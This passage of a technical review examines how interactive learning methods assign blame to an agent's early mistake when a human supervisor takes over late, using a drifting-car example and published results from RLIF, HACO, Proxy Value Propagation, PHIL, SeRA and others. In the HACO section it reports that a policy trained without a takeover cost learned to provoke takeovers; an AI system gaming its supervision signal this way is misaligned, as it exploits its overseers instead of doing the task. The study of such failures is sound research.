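Here δ is how much worse an action has to be before the supervisor objects, and ε measures how often the learned policy's choices differ from those of the expert and the reference policy. With a discount of 0.99, the extra term is 100δε. The proof assumes that each takeover depends on the action the policy is choosing at that moment. A supervisor who takes over 22 steps late breaks this assumption, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that RLIF performs worse when takeovers come a fixed number of steps late.

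Human supervisors trained a real robot arm on two tasks. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 trials after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95%. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, or five seconds, so even a penalty at the last step would keep 61% of its size when carried back to the first. Luo and colleagues did not measure how late the takeovers came.

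RLIF is still a reference point for newer systems. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lists it alongside HIL-SERL, a system that stores the human's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, replaces the single penalty with penalties on the last few transitions before a takeover. The last transition gets the largest penalty, and earlier transitions get smaller ones because they are less certain to have contributed. To keep these penalties from outweighing the reward for success, *Res-HIL* applies them only before the first few takeovers in each attempt.

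An illustration in *Res-HIL* uses a series of three transitions, which for the car would be steps 59 to 61. A series of 22 would reach the wrong turn and give it its own penalty. If the penalty shrank by a tenth with each step back, the wrong turn would get 11% of the largest one. Backups would add the later penalties to this, and a possible correction at step 55 would not cancel the wrong turn's own penalty. Like any long window, the series would also penalize harmless actions.

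### Eligibility traces

An *eligibility trace* can carry blame across many steps in a single update. It is a running record of the policy's recent actions in which older entries fade. COACH, the method in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, uses such traces for a trainer's praise and criticism. At each step t, the program updates the trace e:

e ← λ · e + ∇ log π(a_{t−d} | s_{t−d}).

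The second term is the change in the policy's weights that would make an action more probable. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the contribution of older actions, and d is the assumed human delay in steps. When feedback f arrives, the program changes the weights by f · e times a step size. Feedback of −1 therefore makes all the actions in the trace less probable, especially the newest.

In the COACH experiment, a small wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The delay d was set to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, the lower end of the paper's range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for human delays. The trace accounts for longer delays. For ordinary praise and criticism, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. A stronger signal, worth +4, used a λ of 0.9999, and the weight then took almost four minutes to halve. The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes,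 so the strong signal rewarded more or less everything it had done in the session.

At ten decisions a second, the ordinary setting corresponds to a delay of 2 steps and a λ of about 0.86. Treat the drifting car's takeover as a signal of −1 that arrives just after the action at step 61:

| Delay setting d | Newest action in the trace | Weight of step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Step 59 | 0.05 |
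| 10 steps | Step 51 | 0.18 |
| 20 steps | Step 41 | 0.86 |
| 21 steps | Step 40 | 1 |
| 22 steps | Step 39 | 0 |

The wrong turn still gets some of the blame if d is too small, but it gets none if d is even one step too large. An engineer should therefore set d near the short end of the measured delays and use a slowly fading trace to cover the longer ones.

Takeovers alone could in principle train a policy this way, even though they are always a negative signal. Lowering the probability of one action raises the probability of the others, so if takeovers follow an action no more often than they follow the alternatives in the same state, the changes to its probability cancel out over many drives. This cancellation does not occur in Deep TAMER.

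COACH's own evidence, however, comes from key presses by a trainer who was one of the researchers. The robot learned all five behaviours, including two for which the trainer combined simpler skills. TAMER failed to learn those two. The experiment doesn't show how well a trace works when the delay is two seconds or more. With delays that long, it would take many takeovers to separate one bad action from its neighbours.

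### Proxy Value Propagation: blame that turns into praise

RLIF penalises the last action the policy carried out. At step 62 the policy also proposed keeping the wheel straight, but the human overrode it. The program can't use an ordinary backup to penalise this proposal, because the car never carried it out and the recording has no next state for it.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, get round this by setting the Q-values directly. At every step of a takeover, the program records both the human's action a_h and the policy's proposal a_n. It labels the first +1 and the second −1, then spreads these labels through backups without any reward. The loss has three terms:

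[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]² + [Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]².

The first two apply only while the human is driving. The third applies to every transition and takes its maximum over all actions a′ in the next state. Peng and colleagues used a discount of 0.99.

When a takeover is late, this loss has the odd effect of crediting the actions that led to it for bringing the car to a state where the human knew what to do. At step 62, steering left has a label of +1 and holding the wheel straight has −1. The backup from step 61 uses the higher value, so it pulls the value of the car's last drifting action towards 0.99 × 1 = +0.99. Repeated backups pull the value of the wrong turn at step 40 towards 0.99²², or about +0.80. The −1 doesn't affect earlier steps, because the backup uses only the maximum.

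These numbers are derived from the published loss, not measured in an experiment, and real ones would differ because a neural network has to fit many labels at once. For continuous actions such as steering, Peng and colleagues also built on TD3, a learning algorithm that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the policy would choose. The backup therefore carries blame (−0.99) until the policy has learned to steer left at step 62, and praise after that.

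Even so, the method worked well. Peng and colleagues trained it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, and tested the resulting policies on new roads without a supervisor:

| Method | Steps of training | Steps driven by the human | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| The same without backups | 40,500 | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 45,000 | 35,800 | 46.5% |
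| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 4.5% |

The backups clearly helped, although the researchers repeated the other runs fewer times than those of the full method. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) later used a version of the method to train two real robots from scratch in 15 minutes each, one to navigate safely and one to follow a person.

The results were probably good because labels covered most situations. The human drove for more than a third of all steps, and the researchers advised participants to keep full control for the first one or two drives. Holding the wheel straight in the middle of a lane would then have a label of +1 from those drives. The wrong turn's +0.80 is 0.20 lower, so the policy would still choose correctly.

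If no human had driven in that part of the road, holding the wheel straight would have no label and its value could stay near 0, which would make the wrong turn look better. This is more likely for a nearly finished policy with rare, late takeovers than for a policy that learns from scratch beside an attentive human. Peng and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly consider the human's delay, and assume an attentive supervisor throughout training.

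*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses almost the same loss with the signs reversed. The policy's action gets +1 if it differs enough from the human's, and the human's action gets −1. A high value now indicates trouble, and the maximum carries that value back to earlier steps. On the car's recording, the loss would pull step 61 towards +0.99 and step 40 towards +0.80.

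The program uses these values to decide when to ask for help, not to choose actions. This limit is sensible because taking the maximum means assuming that the policy will pick the most troubling action at every later step, so a state where a mistake is merely possible can look almost as bad as one where it is about to happen.

### HACO: a separate value for takeovers

HACO, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, uses separate value functions for praise and blame. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train one, Q, to favour the human's actions and another, Q_int, to predict the penalty for future takeovers. The policy maximises Q − Q_int, plus a bonus for varied actions.

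The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the human's, where each action is a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose at step 62 the policy proposes (0, 0.5), straight ahead with some acceleration, and the human chooses (−0.5, 0.5), left with the same acceleration. The angle is 45 degrees, so the cost is 0.29.

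The backup for Q_int is

Q_int(s, a) ← C(s, a) + γ · average of Q_int(s′, a′),

where C is the cost and the average runs over the actions that the current policy would choose. As long as the policy still wants to drive straight on at step 62, the cost travels back. It reaches step 40 as 0.29 × 0.99²², or 0.23. The human's good action at step 62 cannot hide it, as it does in Proxy Value Propagation.

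Whether this outweighs the misplaced praise depends on the scale of the two value functions. If Q had the same scale as in Proxy Value Propagation, the wrong turn would score 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57. That is lower than the score for holding the wheel straight with a label of +1, but higher than the score for doing so without that label. A constant cost of 1 would cancel the praise exactly. The protection also fades once the policy has learned the late correction, because its preferred action at step 62 then has a low takeover cost.

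Li and colleagues tried a constant cost of 1. The car learned to stay at its starting point, and its success rate was 0%. They suspect late takeovers were the cause, because the policy may already be making the right correction when the human steps in, and a constant cost penalises it anyway. Their cosine formula assigns a low cost in that case, which protects a good late action from blame, but only the value function's backups can carry the blame to the earlier mistake.

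Removing the takeover cost also reduced success to 0%, because the car learned to provoke takeovers. With the cosine cost, success was 83% after 30,000 training steps, about 8,300 of them driven by the human. Each of the two altered versions probably had only one training run, but such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The 83% itself looks less reliable, because when Peng and colleagues ran HACO in the same simulator, it succeeded in 35.5% of tests with a steering wheel and 13.9% with a keyboard. Their own method, Proxy Value Propagation, has no takeover cost and reached 80.8% with the wheel and 85.7% with the keyboard. They attribute HACO's poor results to extreme control inputs, which its unbounded values can exaggerate. But Proxy Value Propagation also limits the values, balances human and policy data in each batch, and uses a policy without random variation, so the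 comparison doesn't show that a takeover cost is unnecessary.

### Predicting takeovers directly

A program can avoid chains of backups by learning to predict takeovers from a sequence of actions. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did this with a small wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed the robot and switched off its autonomy whenever it hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway.

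Their neural network takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts for each future step the probability that the person will have taken over. The robot searches thousands of sequences for the one with the lowest sum of these probabilities, carries out its first action and plans again. Because takeovers are rare, half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in one.

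Such a network could compare two plans for the car at step 40, "turn right, then hold straight" and "hold straight throughout". A single training example connects the wrong turn to the takeover if the sequences are long enough to include step 62, but the two plans look equally safe if the sequences are only ten steps long. The network can also rate "turn right, then correct at step 50" as safe, so, like an optimal value function, it may not penalize a mistake that the plan later repairs.

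Kahn and colleagues trained three methods on 17.4 kilometres of driving with 1,926 takeovers, then tested them on 2.3 kilometres of new pavement:

| Method | Average distance between takeovers |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Behaviour cloning, without the last 2 m before each takeover | 13.4 m |
| Value learning with a reward of −1 for a takeover | 2.0 m |

The last row is limited evidence against carrying a penalty back through a value function, because other disadvantages may explain the value learner's result. The value learner worked from compressed images, used an older algorithm, and had to learn from a fixed set of recordings, which such algorithms often handle badly. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild it without the original code. RLIF succeeded with nearly the same reward by using a newer algorithm and collecting fresh data as the policy improved.

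*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies takeover prediction to a robot hand with 16 joints. Its method, WHIRL, starts from a policy cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations per task and learns small corrections to it. The operator takes control with a foot pedal, and a network learns to predict from the current state and action whether the pedal will be down at the next step. The network also predicts the next state, the reward and whether the attempt will end.

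WHIRL uses the takeover prediction only when it trains the policy. The policy's training objective includes

predicted reward − 1.0 · (chance that the attempt ends) − 0.4 · (chance of a takeover) − 1.0 · (uncertainty).

Yin and colleagues deliberately keep the takeover term out of the backups. The term predicts what one operator tends to do, which depends on that person's habits and attention as well as on real danger. In a value function, errors in the prediction would spread to all earlier states, and the penalty would compete with the reward for success. These are good reasons for caution, but when a takeover comes late, the same spreading would also carry blame back to the mistake.

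The table compares WHIRL with two other methods that start from the same cloned policy. None had human help during the test.

| Task | Learning without takeovers | Learning with takeovers but no prediction | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a Lego piece | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
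| Pull a drawer | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, fill it and close it | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Takeovers alone made almost no difference to the final success rate, but WHIRL did better on every task. It also needed less help. By the end of training on the drawer-pulling task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps with WHIRL, compared with 11.3% without prediction.

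Yin and colleagues switched off the takeover term on two tasks to see where the gain came from. The need for human help then fell more slowly, and it fell slowest when they removed all the predictions. They did not report success rates for these versions, so the other predictions may account for much of the higher success. Each method had only one training run per task, and the single operator knew which method was running. The advantage over learning with takeovers alone was statistically significant on the three picking tasks but not on the two drawer tasks.

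The experiment does not test delayed takeovers, because the operator followed a fixed rule and stepped in when the hand was about to leave its workspace or had lost its grip on the object. Predicting one step ahead suits such takeovers. On the car's recording, this prediction would flag step 61, and probably some steps before it if takeovers come at slightly different times on other drives. It would not flag step 40, which is 22 steps before the takeover.

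### The data needed to reach step 40

The methods differ in what a recording must contain before they can blame a mistake 22 steps old:

| Method | What the recording must contain | What limits how far back blame reaches |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | Every transition from the mistake to the takeover | The discount and the number of backups |
| COACH | The policy's recent actions and their probabilities | The delay setting and how fast the trace fades |
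| Proxy Value Propagation | Human driving in states like the one at step 40, with the policy's proposals | How much normal driving the human has demonstrated |
| HACO | The same, plus every transition from the mistake to the takeover | The discount and the size of the takeover cost |
| LaND | Unbroken action sequences that include both the mistake and the takeover | The length of the predicted sequence |
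| WHIRL | A log of who had control at each step | One step, unless the network predicts further ahead |

If an engineer saves storage by keeping only the last 15 steps before each takeover, RLIF, HACO and LaND can't solve the problem, because backups would stop at step 47. Dropping steps at random also breaks the chain of backups, unless the program stores the number of skipped steps and their total reward.

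To assign blame to a wrong turn, a value function needs data showing what happens when the car holds its course in a similar state. Uneventful drives supply plenty of examples if the policy turns wrongly only occasionally. But if it turns wrongly every time it reaches a particular stretch of road, the estimated value of holding course there is a guess based on other roads, however long the recordings are. Human driving on that stretch, drives by an older policy, or small random variations in steering can provide the missing examples.

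The recordings also need examples of corrections during the drift. If nobody ever steers left between steps 41 and 61, the recordings contain no evidence that a correction would have worked until step 55, and the program may treat the whole drift as unrecoverable. It would then blame step 40, but for the wrong reason, and the policy would not learn to recover. A supervisor who sometimes takes over at step 50 supplies the missing examples.

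## Supplying better actions for the steps around the takeover

A learner that has correctly blamed the turn at step 40 still has to find a better action. If the policy steered 5 degrees to the right at that step, ruling out that angle leaves every other angle as a candidate.

The human's actions come from later states than the agent's actions before the takeover. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a system for correcting robots, treats a fixed number of steps before the takeover as evidence of the failing behaviour. It treats the human's steps as the preferred way to continue from the state the robot has reached.

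Training on late corrections can therefore teach a policy to recover from errors without teaching it to avoid them. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, found direct evidence of this with a real robot arm. They collected one set of corrections from an operator who watched the arm and stepped in when an error occurred or looked likely, and another from an operator who saw a preview of the arm's planned motion and stepped in beforehand. They trained policies by behaviour cloning on each set and counted the recovery movements the arm made when nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful runs per set, the policies trained on the first set made 214 of these movements, and those trained on the second made 21. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases, so the difference probably comes from what the corrections showed.

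### Blending backwards from the takeover

The oldest remedy is to guess the missing actions from the human's first one. In *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018) kept a small self-driving car's last few steps in a queue. When someone took over, the program altered the queued actions and added them to the training set. They tested linear, logarithmic and exponential formulas for altering the actions, and the linear one worked best.

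Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, call this *backtracking*. Their program interpolates between the agent's action M steps before the takeover and the human's first action. With a linear formula, the new action for the step that came j steps before a takeover at step t is

a′ = (1 − j/M) · (human's action at t) + (j/M) · (agent's action at t − M).

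The method assumes that the agent's action at t − M was a good one, and that the right action then changed smoothly into the human's. Suppose the supervisor of the drifting car steers 6 degrees left at step 62:

| Step | State of the car | Recorded steering | Blend with M = 15 | Blend with M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Centred, pointing straight | 0° | Not used | 0.2° left |
| 40 | Centred, pointing straight | 5° right | Not used | 1.6° left |
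| 50 | 35 cm off centre | 0° | 1.2° left | 3.6° left |
| 61 | 73 cm off centre | 0° | 5.6° left | 5.8° left |

The blends at steps 50 and 61 are useful because the car is drifting right, so steering left is correct, and no human demonstrated it there. With M = 30, the program also replaces the wrong turn with a label closer to the correct 0 degrees, but it worsens the labels for the seven good steps before the turn. If 5 degrees of steering for one step turns the car by 2 degrees, a car that followed the labels for steps 33 to 39 would already point about 2 degrees left by step 40, an error as large as the original mistake but in the opposite direction.

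This bias would partly cancel out if the policy made wrong turns equally often to both sides, because the blends in the middle of the lane would then point both ways, but not if the policy favoured one side. The problem is worse with M = 22, because the queue starts at step 40 and the method uses the wrong turn itself as its example of good driving.

A blend can also be worse than both actions it combines. If the policy steers right to pass a parked lorry and the human steers left to pass it, the average of the two actions steers towards the lorry. Averaging is safest when the right correction is a matter of degree, as with a slow drift.

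### Aiming at a later state

Bi and colleagues' second idea was to split the policy in two. The upper part learns to predict a *sub-goal*, a list of numbers describing the state the car should reach k steps from now. The lower part chooses an action that leads there.

Nobody labels the sub-goals. The program takes the state that the car actually reached k steps later and treats it as the goal. If training only reduced the distance between predicted and reached states, the network could succeed by giving every state the same description. The program therefore also compares each prediction with a randomly chosen state, and minimises

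(e^{d₊} / (e^{d₊} + e^{d₋}))²,

where d₊ is the distance from the prediction to the state reached and d₋ the distance to the random state. This pulls the prediction towards the first and away from the second.

Sub-goals help with a late takeover if the human corrects the problem within k steps, because the state reached is then about the same as after a prompt takeover. Bi and colleagues state this as an assumption and note that it holds better for large k. However, a distant goal makes the lower part's job harder, since many different actions could lead to it.

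In tests of k from 1 to 15 in CARLA, a driving simulator, at four decisions a second, k = 5 (1.25 seconds) worked best. That is too short for the drifting car. At 1.25 seconds after the wrong turn, the car is more than 40 centimetres off centre and nobody has taken over yet, so the program would learn this position as a goal. To aim at the middle of the lane, k would have to cover both the 2.2-second delay and the time the supervisor needs to steer back.

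The CARLA experiment began with 30 minutes of recorded driving, followed by 15-minute drives in town traffic. A person stepped in only when the car was about to crash or leave its lane. Backtracking and sub-goals each increased the time and distance between takeovers, and using both increased them most. With backtracking, a single-level policy received 23 frames of data per takeover, compared with 17 when it learned from human actions alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra frames.

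Bi and colleagues tested backtracking without sub-goals on a real one-tenth-scale truck driving among pedestrians. The truck needed fewer corrections in successive rounds in all four situations tested, such as following a pedestrian or stopping for one who crosses. Almost any correction method could produce this effect over successive rounds, so the test shows that backtracking can work outside a simulator but does not measure its advantage over other methods.

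### Returning the robot to an earlier state

A robot at a workbench can sometimes return to a state from before things went wrong, so that a person can show what to do there. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) does this with several robot arms. The system continually scores how far each run has departed from the closest human demonstration. When the score passes a threshold at step t₀, the arm returns to the latest earlier step at which the score was at most a fifth of its value at t₀. People put the objects back in place, and an operator takes over from there.

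Over three rounds on four tasks, the success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius, which collects corrections from wherever the robot has ended up. The gains were noticeably smaller when Yu and colleagues removed the rewinding. The advantage was largest in tasks where a failure is hard to undo. For instance, even a human operator has difficulty hanging up a mug that has fallen on its side.

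The rewind may still not reach back to the mistake. If the score followed the drifting car's distance from the centre, which is 77 centimetres at step 62, the rule would go back to step 44, where the distance is 14 centimetres. The human would then demonstrate a useful early correction, but not how to drive straight at step 40. The rule also requires people to restore the scene each time.

*RaC* (2025) has the operator take over, steer the robot back to a familiar position, and then demonstrate the correct movement. To show which positions are familiar, the software colours the camera image according to how often the gripper was there during the original demonstrations. The policy thus learns both how to return to a familiar position and how to try again, although neither demonstration necessarily starts from the state in which the policy went wrong.

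### Showing the supervisor where the agent is heading

On a road, the alternative to rewinding is to get the supervisor to act sooner. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) draw the agent's predicted path on the screen as a row of dots. The dots show where the agent would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating its current action. The supervisor takes over if the dots lead to a collision or off the road.

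The forecast refreshes once a second, and for the drifting car the timing matters a lot. If it refreshes at step 40, it assumes the wheel stays 5 degrees right and shows the car leaving its lane after seven steps. The real policy would have straightened the wheel, so the forecast exaggerates the mistake and makes it easier to notice. If it refreshes at step 41, the wheel is straight again and the forecast's dots end 38 centimetres off centre, which may look harmless. The next forecast, at step 51, ends two centimetres from the point where the car leaves its lane. A supervisor who reacted to it would still take over well before step 62.

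The method also makes each correction count more than once. At every step of a takeover, the program notes the human's action a_h and the action a_n that the policy would have taken. It predicts the next L states that would follow from a_n, and records for each of them, as well as for the current state, that a_h is better than a_n. The policy then minimises the sum of two losses:

−log σ(β · log π(a_h | s̃) − β · log π(a_n | s̃)) − log π(a_h | s).

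The first term applies to the current and predicted states s̃. The loss falls as a_h becomes more probable relative to a_n, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly it responds. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning and applies only in states s where the human was driving.

Suppose the supervisor takes over at step 51 and steers 3 degrees left when the policy would go straight. With L = 4, the program also assumes that 3 degrees left is better than straight in four states the supervisor never faced, with the car between 42 and 52 centimetres off centre. That is true here, even though a sharper turn might be better still. The assumption can fail if circumstances change, as when a supervisor steers left into a gap in traffic that has closed a few steps later. Cai and colleagues' simplest forecast would not show the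 gap closing, because it treats all other vehicles as stationary.

They prove a bound that expresses this trade-off. For a small enough β, the policy's shortfall from the human's performance is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

The term ε measures how well training has minimised the first loss. δ_dist is the difference between the states the agent visits and those in the recorded comparisons, and falls as L grows. δ_pref measures how far the recorded pairs of actions differ from what the human and the policy would have done in those states, and rises with L. In the driving task, success was highest at L = 4 and declined with longer horizons.

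The forecasts run forwards, so they do not supply an action for any step before the takeover. If the supervisor ignores the dots until step 62, the extra comparisons describe a car that has already reached the edge of its lane. The method prevents the wrong turn only if the forecast prompts the supervisor to take over close to that turn.

### Results of Predictive Preference Learning

Five people supervised the driving experiment in MetaDrive, and trained neural networks replaced them in further tests. The closest competitor in most of these tests was Proxy Value Propagation, shown here after a much shorter training period than in its own study:

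| Supervisor and task | Method | Training steps | Steps by the supervisor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, driving | Predictive Preference Learning | 10,000 | 2,900 | 76% |
| People, driving | Proxy Value Propagation | 10,000 | 4,900 | 46% |
| Network, driving | Predictive Preference Learning | 6,000 | 1,200 | 80% |
| Network, driving | Proxy Value Propagation | 10,000 | 2,500 | 56% |
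| Network, wiping a table | Predictive Preference Learning | 2,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Network, wiping a table | Proxy Value Propagation | 4,000 | 2,300 | 58% |
| Network, fitting a ring over a peg | Predictive Preference Learning | 200,000 | 48,000 | 51% |
| Network, fitting a ring over a peg | Proxy Value Propagation | 200,000 | 49,000 | 35% |

The new policies succeeded nearly as often as the supervising networks, which themselves succeeded in only 83%, 84% and 60% of their attempts at the three tasks.

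In the driving tests with a network, the supervisor used the same forecast to decide when to take over for every method, so the difference in those rows must come from how the methods used the corrections. That difference is good evidence for the comparisons in predicted states, but it doesn't measure how much earlier a person takes over with a forecast on the screen.

Other tests changed one part of the method at a time, with 10,000 steps of driving:

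| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Simple physical model for the forecast | 78% |
| Behaviour cloning only | 42% |
| Copying the human's action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

The fourth row is the most informative about missing actions. Copying the human's action into states the human never faced did slightly worse than leaving those states out, but assuming only that the human's action was better than the policy's nearly doubled the success rate. A correction that is too weak or too strong for a later state can still be better than what the agent was about to do.

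Even that weaker assumption often fails with real people. In the supervised arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. By that measure, which again relies on the researchers' reference policy, at least three in ten comparisons would wrongly favor the human's action even before the program copied them to any predicted states. Cai and colleagues, however, assume the supervisor always knows and demonstrates the best action, and they tested their method only in simulation.

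### Comparing unexecuted plans with what the human did

PHIL, the method Jiang and colleagues tested on the real arm, avoids carrying actions over to predicted states. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's planned path in the room. The policy plans 1.5 seconds of movement at a time, as 30 actions, and replans every half second.

During a takeover the policy keeps planning, but the arm does not carry the plans out. The program pairs each of these plans, A⁻, with the 30 actions that the arm actually performed from the same moment, A⁺. Training adds the following loss to ordinary imitation of the original demonstrations:

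−log σ(β · [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]),

where ℓ is the policy's imitation loss, which is low for actions that the policy already tends to produce. The policy learns to favour what the arm did over what it had planned.

Both sequences start in a state the operator faced, so the method does not have to guess what the operator would have done in other states. It does assume that the operator's continuation was better than every plan shown during the takeover except the last, which the operator accepted by letting go. Delay in letting go is therefore a second source of error. If the operator takes a second to notice that the plan has become acceptable, the method marks one or two good plans as bad.

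Unlike Cai and colleagues' forecast, the longer preview shows the policy's real plan, which for the drifting car would be "turn right, then hold straight". A 1.5-second preview from step 40 would end with the car about 52 centimetres off centre and still in its lane. This preview would be more accurate than a forecast that repeats the turn, but less alarming.

Jiang and colleagues trained policies on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five runs of corrections for each policy. Averaged over tasks and amounts of demonstration data, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials and HG-DAgger in 44.0%. With a larger, broadly pretrained robot model, the success rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. However, PHIL used early corrections in these comparisons, while HG-DAgger used late ones.

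A further experiment separated the two factors, using the smallest amount of demonstration data. These are averages over the four tasks, where the policy succeeded in 16% of trials before any corrections:

| Corrections used | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Five late runs | 37% | 31% |
| Five early runs | 40% | 54% |
| Three late runs and two early ones | 52% | 12% |

Early takeovers alone made little difference to HG-DAgger's success rate, and PHIL's comparisons did not help when takeovers were late. The gain came from combining early takeovers with the comparisons. An engineer whose supervisors take over late therefore has no reason to expect PHIL's loss to help without the preview.

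In the last row, which mixes early and late corrections, HG-DAgger almost matched PHIL's best result, while PHIL did worse than the uncorrected policy. One possible reason is that early and late corrections contain conflicting movements in similar states, and training on comparisons pushes the policy away from one movement as well as towards another. Real supervisors will also produce this mixture, because they will still miss some errors even with a preview. Each result covers 25 trials per task, so small differences mean little, but PHIL's performance collapsed in all four tasks.

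### Relabelling old drives with a later policy

After a policy improves, it may produce a better action for step 40 than an earlier version did. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) uses this to fill in actions for steps at which no human was in control. Its method, SeRA, saves a copy of the policy after every round of training. It runs the later copies on the recorded states and takes the newest copy's action as a proposed new label.

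The program accepts a label only if at least ten later copies exist and their answers vary little. Because the copies could all share the same error, the program defines a set of acceptable actions around the label instead of training the policy to reproduce it exactly. The set's radius is the distance between the label and the recorded action. Training makes actions inside this set more probable.

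Suppose the later copies agree on steering 1 degree left at step 40, where the recording has 5 degrees right. The distance is 6 degrees, so the set runs from 7 degrees left to 5 degrees right. It includes the correct action, 0 degrees, although the label is slightly wrong. If the copies agree on 4 degrees right, the radius is only 1 degree, and the set runs from 3 to 5 degrees right, which excludes the correct action. If they repeat the wrong turn exactly, the set contains only that turn.

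SeRA assumes that each set contains a best possible action. For a single steering angle, this means that the later policies must already have moved at least halfway from the mistaken angle to the correct one. The method can apply an improvement to old recordings only if the later policies have already learned it. If all the corrections began at the edge of the lane, those policies may have learned little about driving in the middle.

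Li and colleagues compared SeRA with methods that copy the robot's old actions, using the same underlying learning algorithm for all of them. The simulation figures are averages over five tasks. "Live" means each method collected its own corrections, and "fixed" means all of them learned from the same recordings.

| How the method treats steps without a human label | Simulation, live | Simulation, fixed |
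|---|---|---|
| Leaves out any action sequence that a human did not fully control | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Copies the robot's actions (Intervention Weighted Regression) | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| Copies them except just before a takeover (Sirius) | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Copies the new labels exactly | 79.2% | 54.8% |
| Keeps the human part of mixed sequences, without new labels | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| SeRA | 94.7% | 97.0% |

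More than half of SeRA's advantage over the first row comes from keeping the human's actions in sequences that a human only partly controlled, which requires no guessing. New labels add about two to three percentage points. Copying these labels exactly is risky, and so is accepting them without checking for agreement. When Li and colleagues removed the agreement check, success in an assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%.

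When a real robot had to pick two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 60% without the new labels and 40% for the method in the first row. With so few trials, the difference between 60% and 80% could be chance, but the difference between 40% and 80% is less likely to be.

None of these tests shows that SeRA repairs the effects of late takeovers. In simulation, a program with perfect knowledge of the task took over as soon as the robot's action differed too much from its own. The later policies therefore learned from corrections made soon after the mistakes, unlike in the example of the drifting car, where the supervisor takes over late.

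Li and colleagues suggest asking a person for more help in states where copies of the policy disagree. For the car, an engineer could replay the drive up to step 40, pause it and ask the supervisor how to steer from that state. Disagreement would not reveal a wrong turn that every copy made confidently, so some of the questions should also cover randomly chosen steps from the window before each takeover.

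## Dividing the credit when a human rescued the episode

Many robot-training systems also record whether each attempt at a task, called an *episode*, succeeded or failed. If a human took over partway through, the result depends on both the agent's actions and the human's. Marking every step as a success because the episode succeeded can reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

### A rescued drive

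Suppose the drifting car's drive continues after the takeover:

| Steps | Driver | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | Policy | Drives well |
| 40 to 61 | Policy | Turns wrongly and drifts |
| 62 to 80 | Human | Steers back to the middle of the lane |
| 81 to 150 | Policy | Reaches the destination |

The only reward is 1 at step 150, and the discount is 0.99. If the program values each step by the discounted reward that followed it, the wrong turn at step 40 is worth 0.99¹¹⁰, or 0.33. Holding the wheel straight at that step might have brought the car in ten steps sooner, which would make it worth 0.37. The gap is less than 0.04, compared with 0.81 under RLIF's takeover penalty.

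The wrong turn can even look better than holding the wheel straight. Suppose the policy also makes other mistakes that nobody catches, so that only 70% of drives without a takeover reach the destination, while rescued drives always do. Holding the wheel straight is then worth 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26, less than the 0.33 for the wrong turn.

Now suppose the policy hits a parked van at step 150. A label for the whole episode marks the human's steering from step 62 to step 80 as part of a failure, although that steering kept the car on the road. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a similar error in language models that use software tools. If the model's next call repairs the problem caused by a failed tool call, but the final answer is still wrong, the repair gets negative credit.

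Backups that use the current policy's values may not immediately credit earlier actions for the human's rescue, because the policy would still go straight at step 62. But the recording doesn't show what happens if the car goes straight there, so the network has to estimate the outcome, and the human's success in the same state can inflate that estimate.

### How HIL-SERL and RECAP label the steps

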